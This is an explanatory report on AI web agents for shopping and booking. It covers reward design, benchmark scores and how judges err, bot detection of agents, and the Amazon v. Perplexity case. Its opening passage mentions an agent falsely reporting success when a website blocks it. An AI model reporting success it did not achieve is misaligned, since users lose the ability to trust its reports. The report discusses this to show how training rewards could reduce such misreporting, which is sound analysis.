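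A better reward would also distinguish an agent's mistakes from obstacles it can't control. Rosset and colleagues give each attempt two scores, one for whether the user got the result and one for how well the agent worked. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass fails on the first score but can get full marks on the second. Rewarding both would reduce the incentive to falsely report success when a website blocks the agent.

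More careful judging takes more computation. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that searches for evidence and gives no verdict on a requirement when the recording contains none. It makes dozens of calls to models and tools for each trajectory, about ten times as many as a simple judge, so it is better suited to training than to checking a purchase while the customer waits.

### Reusable skills

An agent can also improve without any change to its parameters, by keeping a library of procedures that have worked before. *WEBXSKILL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a system of the same name that builds such a library. A model reads old trajectories and picks out sequences of actions that are likely to recur, such as searching for a product. It replaces specific details with blanks, so that "search for a laptop" becomes "search for [product]", and explains each step. The software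 then tests each of these skills and deletes those that don't run. During an errand, it offers the agent only skills that suit the current page.

The agent can run a skill as a single command or read it as instructions and carry out the steps itself. Running a command is quicker, but following instructions makes it easier to adapt if a page has changed. With GPT-5, running skills as commands raised success on 11 live WebVoyager sites from 71.9% to 86.1%. Instructions from skills learned on other websites worked nearly as well, at 85.1%. The weakest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, did better with instructions (84.9%) than with commands (71.9%), perhaps because it was less able to recover when a command failed partway.

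The skills helped only when they had been tested. On WebArena, a set of websites built for research, GPT-5 completed 59.7% of tasks without skills, 69.5% with tested skills, and 55.2% with untested ones. Such testing is difficult for shopping, because nobody can repeatedly test a "place order" skill in a real shop without buying something.

Skills also leave much of the agent's judgement unchanged. In 38% of the WebArena failures, the skills had worked and the agent went wrong afterwards. In the most common type of failure, the agent carried out the procedure correctly but gave a wrong answer at the end. A skill for filling in guest details might save the agent a dozen clicks on the hotel errand, but wouldn't help it notice that the selected rate is non-refundable.

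### Where trained agents still fail

Yang, Wu and colleagues reviewed 100 failed attempts by several versions of their agent on Online-Mind2Web. In 51, the main cause was a problem with the website or access to it, such as a page that didn't load, a restriction on visitors or a CAPTCHA. The agent had usually followed a reasonable plan until then. Another 27 failures came from poor reasoning, missing knowledge or forgotten constraints. On shopping tasks, for example, the agent might match the price, colour and size but forget the minimum rating. In 13 cases the agent misplaced an action, perhaps by clicking the wrong control or failing to notice that a filter hadn't taken effect. The remaining 9 involved unclear tasks or mistakes by the judge.

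The researchers' main results used a specialised browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps browser sessions stable, but they collected these failures without it. With the service, access problems would probably have made up a smaller share. Excluding the 51 access failures, reasoning errors and lost constraints account for 55% of the rest and misplaced actions for 27%. More training could reduce both, but it can't give an agent access to a website whose owner wants to keep it out.

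## How often web agents succeed, and how this is measured

In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 scored 93% on Online-Mind2Web, where agents mostly have to find things, and 6.5% on *ClawBench*, where they have to place orders, book appointments and submit applications. Both tests used live websites. OpenAI reported the first score, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the second. Published success rates for web agents run from about 3% to 97%. A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks required, which harness the model used and who decided what counted as a success.

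### Finding things on live websites

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites, covering shopping, travel, finance and government services. One task is to open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin, and another is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Zhang and colleagues classify the test as read-only because its tasks generally don't require the agent to change anything on the site.

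*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web when developers were reporting very high scores on an older live test, WebVoyager. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of Browser Use, an open-source harness, reported 89% on WebVoyager. With GPT-4o, the same harness scored 30% on Online-Mind2Web, according to Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores. Another agent, Agent-E, scored 73% on WebVoyager and 28% on Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's Operator scored 61% on Online-Mind2Web.

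In the early results, success also fell quickly as tasks got longer. The test's difficulty levels are based on the number of steps a person needs to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 90% of the easy tasks, 49% of the medium ones and 32% of the hard ones.

In 2026, several developers reported scores of 90% or more. Browser Use reported the highest, 97%, for its paid cloud service, but it also built the judge that graded it. TinyFish, another agent, scored 90.0%, and a harness called Agent Browser Protocol scored 90.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. The developers of both published all 300 attempts, so outsiders can check them.

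On Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard of results that the university's researchers have reproduced, the best score is much lower, at 42.3%. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, achieved it with a harness called SeeAct. The leaderboard covers older models and has stopped adding new ones, so this score doesn't refute the 97%. Scores also depend on the harness. With a different one, GPT-5 completed only 32.0% of the same 300 tasks, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.4's results vary by a similar amount, from 93% in OpenAI's own test to 83.4% when Microsoft's researchers used it as the teacher for Fara1.5.

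### Completing an order or a form

ClawBench, published in April 2026, tests agents on tasks closer to the errands people would want to delegate. Its 153 tasks cover 144 live websites and 15 areas of everyday life. The researchers block the message that would place the order, so they can test the final step without buying anything.

A person first completes each task, and the researchers identify the request the browser sends when the person submits the final form. When an agent attempts the task, their software copies the matching request and stops it before it reaches the website. All other traffic goes through, so the agent still deals with the site's real menus, error messages and bot checks. In trials with people, the software stopped the right request in all 153 tasks and never blocked ordinary browsing.

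The copied request shows exactly what the agent tried to submit. For the hotel errand, it would contain the dates, the rate and the guest's name. A judge model compares these details with the person's submission and reviews the trajectory. The agent can take a different route from the person, but it fails if an important detail is wrong or missing, or if it stops before the final step without an accepted reason.

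Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in the same harness, OpenClaw. The last column of the table shows the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| Model | All tasks | Daily life | Travel | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 23.1% | $7.51 | $22.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 25.0% | 30.8% | $1.02 | $3.90 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 30.8% | 0.0% | $0.64 | $2.65 |
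| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 15.4% | 30.8% | $1.55 | $8.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 15.4% | 7.7% | $1.68 | $9.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 5.8% | 15.4% | $3.34 | $34.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 9.6% | 7.7% | $1.91 | $29.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% | $0.11 | $3.37 |

The travel column is weak evidence of which model is best at booking trips. Its percentages imply only 13 tasks, so Qwen leads Sonnet by a single booking. Even over all 153 tasks, Sonnet's 33.3% success rate has a margin of error of about 7 points.

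All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. If each model's failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, all eight would have failed only about 31 of them. This overlap suggests that some tasks or websites were hard for any agent. A person with such a task gains little by switching to another model.

Failed attempts were often long. Sonnet made a median of 64 tool calls, such as clicks and page readings, when it succeeded and 120 when it failed. Its longest failed attempt took 354 calls. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 45 and 74. In many of the failed attempts, the agent kept retrying at a bot check, rereading the same page or trying again to submit. A limit on steps would save some of this time but would also cut off a few slow successes.

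Other attempts ended too early. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task and quit in 85 of its 153 attempts. For six of the eight models, many failures came at the final confirmation page, which the agent reached but did not submit.

Some of those agents may have been cautious rather than incapable. Claude in Chrome, for example, may not make purchases at all, so a user would expect it to stop before buying. Someone willing to check the details and place the order could get more help from these models than their scores suggest. But the test is also easier than real life in some ways. The researchers left out tasks that needed a code sent to a phone or a government ID check, and because orders never reached the shop, agents never had to deal with a declined card.

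These models are also old. Anthropic released a much newer one on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better computer use than earlier versions. Steel.dev still lists Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% as the top ClawBench score. The closest evidence on newer models is Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, which reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 live web tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Some of those tasks involve filling in forms, but Browser Use wrote the test and built the harness. Current models would probably beat 33% on ClawBench, but the BU Bench result can't show by how much.

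### The right form with the wrong details

TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard describes a second, newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms and scores each attempt in two stages. A program first checks whether the agent reached the last step by sending the right kind of request to the right address on the website. A model then checks whether the details in that request match the instructions.

The only entry on the leaderboard, a model listed as Owl Alpha, passed the first check by reaching the right endpoint in 63 tasks (48.5%). It passed both checks in 24 tasks (18.5%), where it also submitted acceptable details. A test that looked only for a submitted form would have counted the other 39 of those 63 tasks as successes too. TIGER-Lab's example of such an error is a food order with the wrong delivery address.

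These 39 cases aren't necessarily silent errors, because the scores don't show what the agent told its user, but they are the kind of failure that the break-even calculation penalised most. The result comes from one model, and the judge may have made mistakes.

### How testing methods move the score

OpenAI reported that Operator completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.6% on their revised version of the test, even though they let a person solve CAPTCHAs and gave the agent another try when a website was down. Two reviewers judged each attempt and agreed 95.9% of the time.

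The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated, because Akkil and colleagues had replaced some easy tasks with harder ones and counted an attempt as a failure if the agent found the answer on a different website. Most of the researchers also work for Emergence AI, which develops its own web agents. But their audit of the original test shows how developers could get very different scores on what look like the same 643 tasks.

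Some tasks had expired, as the Lisbon errand would after May 2027. More than 75 contained fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, and developers moved these forward in different ways. The choice of new date matters because an agent may have to click through more months on a calendar to reach a later one. The revised test sets dates relative to the day of the attempt, such as 20 days ahead.

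Developers also removed or changed tasks. Browser Use removed 55 as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judged many of them only difficult. Skyvern changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. OpenAI removed some tasks without saying which. About 15% of the original tasks barely required a browser, because a model could answer them from memory or with one search.

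Success rates also vary widely between websites. Operator scored 68.6% overall, but it completed every task on Apple's site and only 35% on Booking.com, where the revised tasks require finding a suitable hotel but not reserving it. Tasks took between 29 seconds and nearly 23 minutes, and failures tended to take longer than successes.

Giving an agent extra help can change what its score measures. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) describes ClawBench attempts in which the agent received written guidance matched to the task or website. The researchers drew this guidance partly from the test's own scoring rules and from recordings of people completing the tasks. This is a reasonable way to test whether guidance helps, but the score doesn't measure how well an agent would handle an errand that nobody has demonstrated.

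### When the judge is wrong

People can judge a few hundred attempts, but repeating this for every new model is slow, so most tests use an automatic judge. WebJudge, the usual automatic judge for Online-Mind2Web, agrees with people about 85% of the time. According to Steel.dev, Yutori, which develops the Navigator agent, published both human and automatic scores for four agents.

| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge |
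|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The choice of judge affects how agents rank as well as their scores. Claude 4.0 scores higher than Claude 4.5 with human judges, but nearly 12 points lower with WebJudge.

An automatic judge can make two kinds of mistake, and their effect depends on how good the agent is:

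measured rate = a × s + b × (1 − s)

Here s is the true success rate, a is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and b is the share of failures that it accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 22% of failures, the lower of the two error rates that Rosset and colleagues found for WebJudge. It would understate a true success rate of 90% as 83% and overstate one of 30% as 42%.

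Reviewing only the attempts that an automatic judge didn't pass can inflate a score. Browser Use's developers had people review the WebVoyager attempts that their judge had marked as failures or left undecided, but not those it had passed. For example, if 60 of 100 attempts really succeed and the judge is wrong one time in ten, it passes 54 of the successes and 4 of the failures. A person who reviews only the rejected attempts will find the 6 missed successes but not the 4 false passes, so the final score will be 64% instead of 60%.

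Zhang and colleagues checked their ClawBench judge against a human reviewer for two models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge and the reviewer agreed on 93.5% of tasks, and the judge passed slightly fewer attempts than the reviewer did. This is reassuring because the judge was itself built on Sonnet 4.6 and might have been biased towards that model.

The judge and the reviewer agreed on 85.0% of GPT-5.4's tasks. A judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with the reviewer more often, 92% of the time. The percentages imply that the judge passed 10 tasks, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they passed none of the same tasks. The judge's list of GPT-5.4's successes therefore can't be trusted, though the model's score is clearly low whichever verdicts are right.

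Programs that check the result directly also make mistakes. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, built 65 synthetic websites that record every request an agent makes. A human audit of 120 attempts found that a model judge was right 92.2% of the time and scripted checks 88.9%. If a model judge is wrong on about 8% of attempts even when every request is recorded, a difference of two or three percentage points between agents on a live test may not show that one is better.

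### Replica websites and longer tasks

Researchers can avoid expired tasks and blocked orders by copying websites. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, uses replicas of 11 well-known sites, including Amazon, Airbnb, OpenTable and United Airlines. An agent can place an order on a replica without charging anybody. In one of the 112 tasks, the agent has to rebook the last place the user stayed in London and send the landlord a message. A program checks the result in the site's stored data, as on Fara1.5's synthetic sites.

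The best model in the original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches 75% in Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a later collection of results covering 233 test items, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Like WebFactory's training sites, the replicas don't require the agent to log in or solve CAPTCHAs, and their prices and availability never change.

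Test designers can also leave out kinds of interaction without noticing. Pham-Dinh and colleagues labelled the actions required by 15,700 tasks from four popular tests, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. They then tested ten small open models on their own sites, and none completed more than 24% of the dragging steps. An agent could therefore score well on the older tests but be unable to move the price slider on a hotel site.

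*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on much longer tasks across websites and desktop programs. Its 108 tasks include claiming expenses and filling in a visa form, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 83.5% on an updated version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes about two minutes.

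The test gives two scores. The partial score counts how many of a task's checkpoints the agent reaches, about 27 on average, while full completion requires all of them. Steel.dev lists these recent results:

| System | Partial score | Fully completed | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the test |
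| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | not listed | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Google, best of three runs, offline tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the test |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The test's authors |

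The different conditions make the ranking unreliable, but every system with both scores fully completes far fewer tasks than its partial score might suggest. Full completion is the better guide for purchases, because a hotel booking with the right city, room, price and guest but the wrong arrival date would earn a high partial score and be useless to the traveller. But most bookings are much shorter than these tasks, so the full-completion figures probably understate how often current agents could complete a booking on a website that doesn't obstruct them.

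### How small errors add up

If an errand takes n steps and the agent has an independent chance p of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step would complete a 50-step errand only 61% of the time.

| Steps | 99% accurate | 99% accurate, repairs half its errors | 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
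| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |

The middle column shows the value of noticing mistakes. An agent that picks the wrong day on a calendar can still correct the booking if it reads the summary before it pays. But in *OSWorld 2.0*, agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. They generally operated the controls well but lost track of the user's conditions, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check.

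The formula is only a rough model, because real errors aren't independent. Muse Spark reached 67% of the checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0*. If it had an equal and independent 67% chance at every checkpoint, it would pass all 27 in a task about once in 50,000 attempts, but it did so in 32% of tasks. Its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, perhaps because one early misunderstanding makes it miss many later checkpoints. Preventing that first mistake may help more than making every click slightly more accurate.

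### Succeeding every time

A success rate based on one attempt per task can't show whether an agent would succeed again. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k separate attempts:

pass^k = average over all tasks of pᵢᵏ

where pᵢ is the agent's chance of completing task i. Consider two agents that both have a success rate of 90%. The first has a 90% chance on every task. The second always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth.

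| Attempts at each task | First agent succeeds every time | Second agent succeeds every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

The second agent is much easier to use, because its user soon learns which errand to do by hand and can trust it with the others. The first agent may order the same groceries correctly for a month and then get them wrong, so its user has to keep checking its orders.

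Developers often report the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in several attempts, which makes agents look more reliable. This measure is useful for work such as programming, where a person can test several answers and discard the bad ones, but it is poorly suited to shopping, because a repeated attempt may place a second order.

Still, these figures can help show which kind of failure is more common. OpenAI gives them for SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so it must have failed many of the same tasks repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it eventually solved most of the tasks it had failed at first. If web agents develop in the same way, their failures will become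 rarer but harder to predict.

The way developers summarise repeated runs can hide this. Anthropic reported an average of five runs for Claude Opus 5 on *OSWorld 2.0* (70.6%), while Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon. If scores typically vary by 2 points from run to run, reporting the best of three instead of the average adds about 1.7 points. Neither figure shows how many tasks the agent completed in every run. Zhang and colleagues cite the expense of repeating live tests as a reason for running few repeated trials. Princeton HAL lists a single run for every agent on its Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, and its researchers say they stopped adding new models to concentrate on measuring reliability.

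An agent with a very high success rate can still fail regularly. The highest score any developer has reported on Online-Mind2Web is 97%. At that success rate, a person who delegates one errand a week would see one or two failures a year on average, and would have only about a one-in-five chance of a year without any.

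## Whether websites let agents in

Many websites block web agents, and even a capable agent cannot complete a task on a site that blocks it. Problems with the site or access to it caused about half of the OpenWebRL failures that the researchers reviewed.

### How a site recognises an agent

An agent's maker can identify the agent to websites. A browser sends a short piece of text called the user-agent string with every request for a page, and the maker can put the agent's name in it. The maker can also publish the network addresses that its servers use, or register the agent with a company such as Cloudflare, which screens visitors for many websites.

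Site operators can list the bots they don't want in a file called robots.txt. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added two more OpenAI bots to its list, including the one that fetches live pages to answer ChatGPT users' questions. The file has no legal force and bots can ignore it, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

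Agents don't have to identify themselves, so website operators also look for other signs. The network address can show whether a request comes from a data centre or a home, which makes an agent in a remote browser easier to spot than one in the person's own browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that a local agent often uses a home connection and sends the same generic user-agent string as an ordinary browser. A script on the page can also read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint. Other scripts record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

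If these signs leave doubt, the site can test the visitor. A CAPTCHA is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software, though AI models can now solve some of them. A login page may ask for a code sent to the customer's phone, which stops an agent until the customer steps in but doesn't identify it as an agent. The site's terms of use may also forbid automated visitors. This may give the site's operator grounds to sue, though the terms can't block an agent by themselves.

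### Telling agents from people

To find out how well these signs work, Wang and colleagues built a website with pages for booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They tested seven agents: ChatGPT agent, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude in Chrome, Comet, Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, and 56 students made 546 visits in total. They recorded 418 features of the visitors' browsers and 50 features of their behaviour, then trained a classifier to tell the seven agents and the students apart.

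On visits it had not trained on, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1.000 with both. F1 combines how often the classifier's labels were right with how many of each visitor's sessions it found, and a perfect score is 1.

Fingerprints worked less well because they mostly describe the computer. Atlas, Claude and Browser Use all produced the same fingerprint on a Mac. Agents running on remote computers were more distinctive. For example, the browser Manus used reported no installed fonts.

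Every agent was detectable from its behaviour. Some pasted text into a form or filled each field in a single step. The three that normally typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the students typed far more slowly and much less evenly. The agents also moved down the page in jumps instead of scrolling continuously as a person does.

Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents, while the researchers' classifier caught them all. But the classifier had trained on the same agents doing the same tasks, whereas Cloudflare handles visitors of every kind. A commercial system must also avoid turning away customers. The classifier made no mistakes on roughly 109 human test visits, but so few visits can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 human visits a day would wrongly challenge 2,700 of them. The human visitors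 in the test were students, who may have been unusually easy to recognise as human. Someone who dictates text or controls the computer with a switch may look more like an agent, so behavioural checks could be hardest on some of the people who would gain most from delegating.

All seven agents completed all three tasks on Wang and colleagues' pages, which did not obstruct them. They usually finished within three minutes, although Skyvern took up to ten to book a flight. Agents did far worse on the live websites in ClawBench, where bot checks often obstructed them, but ClawBench's tasks were also harder.

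### Why sites refuse

Site operators had reasons to block automated visitors long before AI agents existed. Bots made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, according to a figure that Wang and colleagues cite, and criminals use them to try stolen passwords on one account after another. An agent that logs in to a customer's account from an unfamiliar computer can look much like a thief with a stolen password. An operator that can't tell them apart may lose less by blocking both than by letting both in.

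Bulk buying is another long-standing problem. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. The law professor Eric Goldman recalls the case in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Consumer agents could cause similar trouble even if nobody intends to resell. If 500 patients each ask an agent to check a dentist's calendar every minute for a cancelled appointment, the site will receive 30,000 extra requests an hour, and a patient who checks by hand will be unlikely to get the appointment.

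Shops also have to handle returns and complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing. Amazon complains that Perplexity's agents give customers worse service, with no personal recommendations and sometimes slower delivery, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is money. It told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising and can't be persuaded to buy extra products, Courthouse News reported. Modern Retail quotes Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI agents, as saying that Amazon wants to be the "front door" of online shopping. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be at stake. Amazon disputes this account, according to FindLaw. Even if Amazon has a commercial motive, it could also have a genuine security concern.

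### The agent as the user's tool

Perplexity's main defence is that its agent acts for a user, with the user's permission, according to MediaPost's *Amazon To Perplexity Agents*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court, arguing that people who use Perplexity's Comet browser are the ones visiting Amazon, as they would be with any other browser. Firefox maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF also worries that large companies use anti-hacking law to bully small developers whose tools let people use websites in new ways.

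Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. It says these apps operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, and that agents should do the same. Amazon has an interest on both sides of this argument, because its own Buy for Me feature orders from other retailers' websites.

Neither comparison is exact. A delivery app takes the order on its own pages, whereas Comet's agent fills in Amazon's pages from the customer's account. Comet also sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity, which an ordinary browser doesn't need to do. The customer's permission is a good answer to the charge that the agent is intruding on the account, but a weaker answer to a shop that doesn't want to deal with agents, since a customer can't normally make a shop accept every way of placing an order.

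### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal test of these arguments is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025 after a year of failed negotiation. Amazon had asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and Perplexity agreed but sent them back when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE. Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter before suing.

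Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It carries criminal penalties, but a company can also sue under it if the access causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win. In the judge's view, Comet's users had given it permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not. Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected, according to Mondaq. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the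 western United States, paused the order before it took effect.

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. Their decision depended on which computers communicate with Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the sequence that the court described:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
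2. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction.
4. The agent carries out the instruction in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges interpreted "access" as entering a computer system, and held that under the act only a person can do this. The agent is "a tool, not a person", so the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary Comet users to prosecution. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

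The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The judges considered Amazon's argument that the agent might not choose the best product or price too abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. They were also unconvinced by its security concerns. On 10 September the court rejected a further bid by Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

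The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, so the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. They also limited the ruling to anti-hacking law and the way Comet worked. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, and the judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Those terms could matter a lot. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public information from LinkedIn did not violate the anti-hacking act. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

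The legal position of remote browsers is also unsettled. An agent that uses a remote browser, such as ChatGPT's, connects to the shop without going through the user's machine. Cooley warns that agents built this way carry a greater legal risk. Gemini Spark can move from the user's Chrome to a remote browser, so its legal position might change partway through a task.

The court's reasoning may also put users at greater legal risk. Goldman points out that if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might sue the user. Suing customers would be unattractive for a shop, but the ruling doesn't prevent it.

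### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon's next dispute was with Meta. Just after Muse launched, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a popup saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had agreed to, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

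Amazon said Meta had never disclosed that Muse would use the store, and that Muse does not identify itself. It also alleged that Muse scraped account data and appeared to capture and store customers' login details.

Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block. When it launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods, because Meta keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use them without reading them. This answers only part of Amazon's complaint, because Meta still stores the passwords, and a customer or a shop may reasonably object to that.

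The day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Constantin notes that both the block and the complaint rely on contract law, which the August ruling had left open to Amazon. If Amazon can show that Comet works differently from how the court described it, it may also be able to revive the anti-hacking claim. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

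### Signed identity

One proposed compromise is for agents to prove who operates them. Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard for this, and bot-detection companies have begun to adopt it. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request with the secret key, including the website's address and the period for which the signature is valid. The site then checks the signature against the public key. An impostor who copies the name in the agent's user-agent string still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

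A valid signature identifies the operator whose agent sent the request. It doesn't identify the customer, prove that the customer approved the purchase or show that the agent has chosen the right room. Sites can use signatures to set different rules for different operators. For example, a ticket seller could admit agents from a company that enforces a limit of two tickets per customer, and withdraw access if the company stopped enforcing it.

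Signatures could therefore help where a site would welcome some agents but can't tell which ones to trust. They do little to get agents into a shop that wants customers to see its advertising or doesn't want agents at all. They make it easier for such a shop to refuse agents, because a single rule can block every request from a named operator with almost no risk of turning away a person. The user-agent string that Perplexity declined to use would also have made its requests easier to block.

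Agent makers have a reason not to sign their agents. Cloudflare failed to detect six of the seven agents in Wang and colleagues' test, so an agent that identifies itself may get into fewer sites than one that doesn't. Malicious operators won't sign either, so a site that blocks every signed agent will mainly turn away honest ones. The signing standard is likely to spread only if enough sites give signed agents better access. Some companies do want the business that agents bring. Shopify, for example, has let agents into the shops that use its software.

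### Refusals and reliability

Even a capable agent can fail often if websites refuse it. In a census of 555 merchant sites, agents that identified themselves as agents could not read 18.9% of the sites, or 43% of the travel sites. Suppose an agent completes 97% of its errands on sites that admit it, but 43% of sites refuse it. If each errand depends on one particular site, the agent will complete only 55% of them.

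The loss is much smaller when any of several sites would do. If three sites are suitable and each has an independent 43% chance of refusing the agent, all three would refuse it only 8% of the time, and the success rate would recover to about 89%. The actual rate would probably be lower, because many sites buy the same bot-detection services and are likely to refuse the same agents. Still, refusals should do less harm to the Lisbon errand, which many hotels could satisfy, than to a booking with a particular airline or dentist.

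An agent may do most of its work before the user learns that the site won't let it finish. Many sites let anyone search but require a login at checkout, so an agent could compare ten hotels and choose a room, then be unable to book it. A site can also start blocking an agent it used to accept. A customer whose Muse agent placed an order at Amazon on Saturday 19 September could not have repeated it the following Monday.

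Advance warning of refusals would save much of the wasted time. With the timings from the earlier break-even example, delegating a 15-minute errand takes 12.6 minutes on average if 43% of attempts end in a refusal and nothing else goes wrong. If the user knew beforehand which sites would refuse and did those errands by hand, the average would fall to 8.7 minutes. An agent's maker could provide some of this warning by publishing a list of the large sites that block its agent, or by having the agent check whether it can log in before it starts to compare rooms.

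## Choosing the right product, room or time

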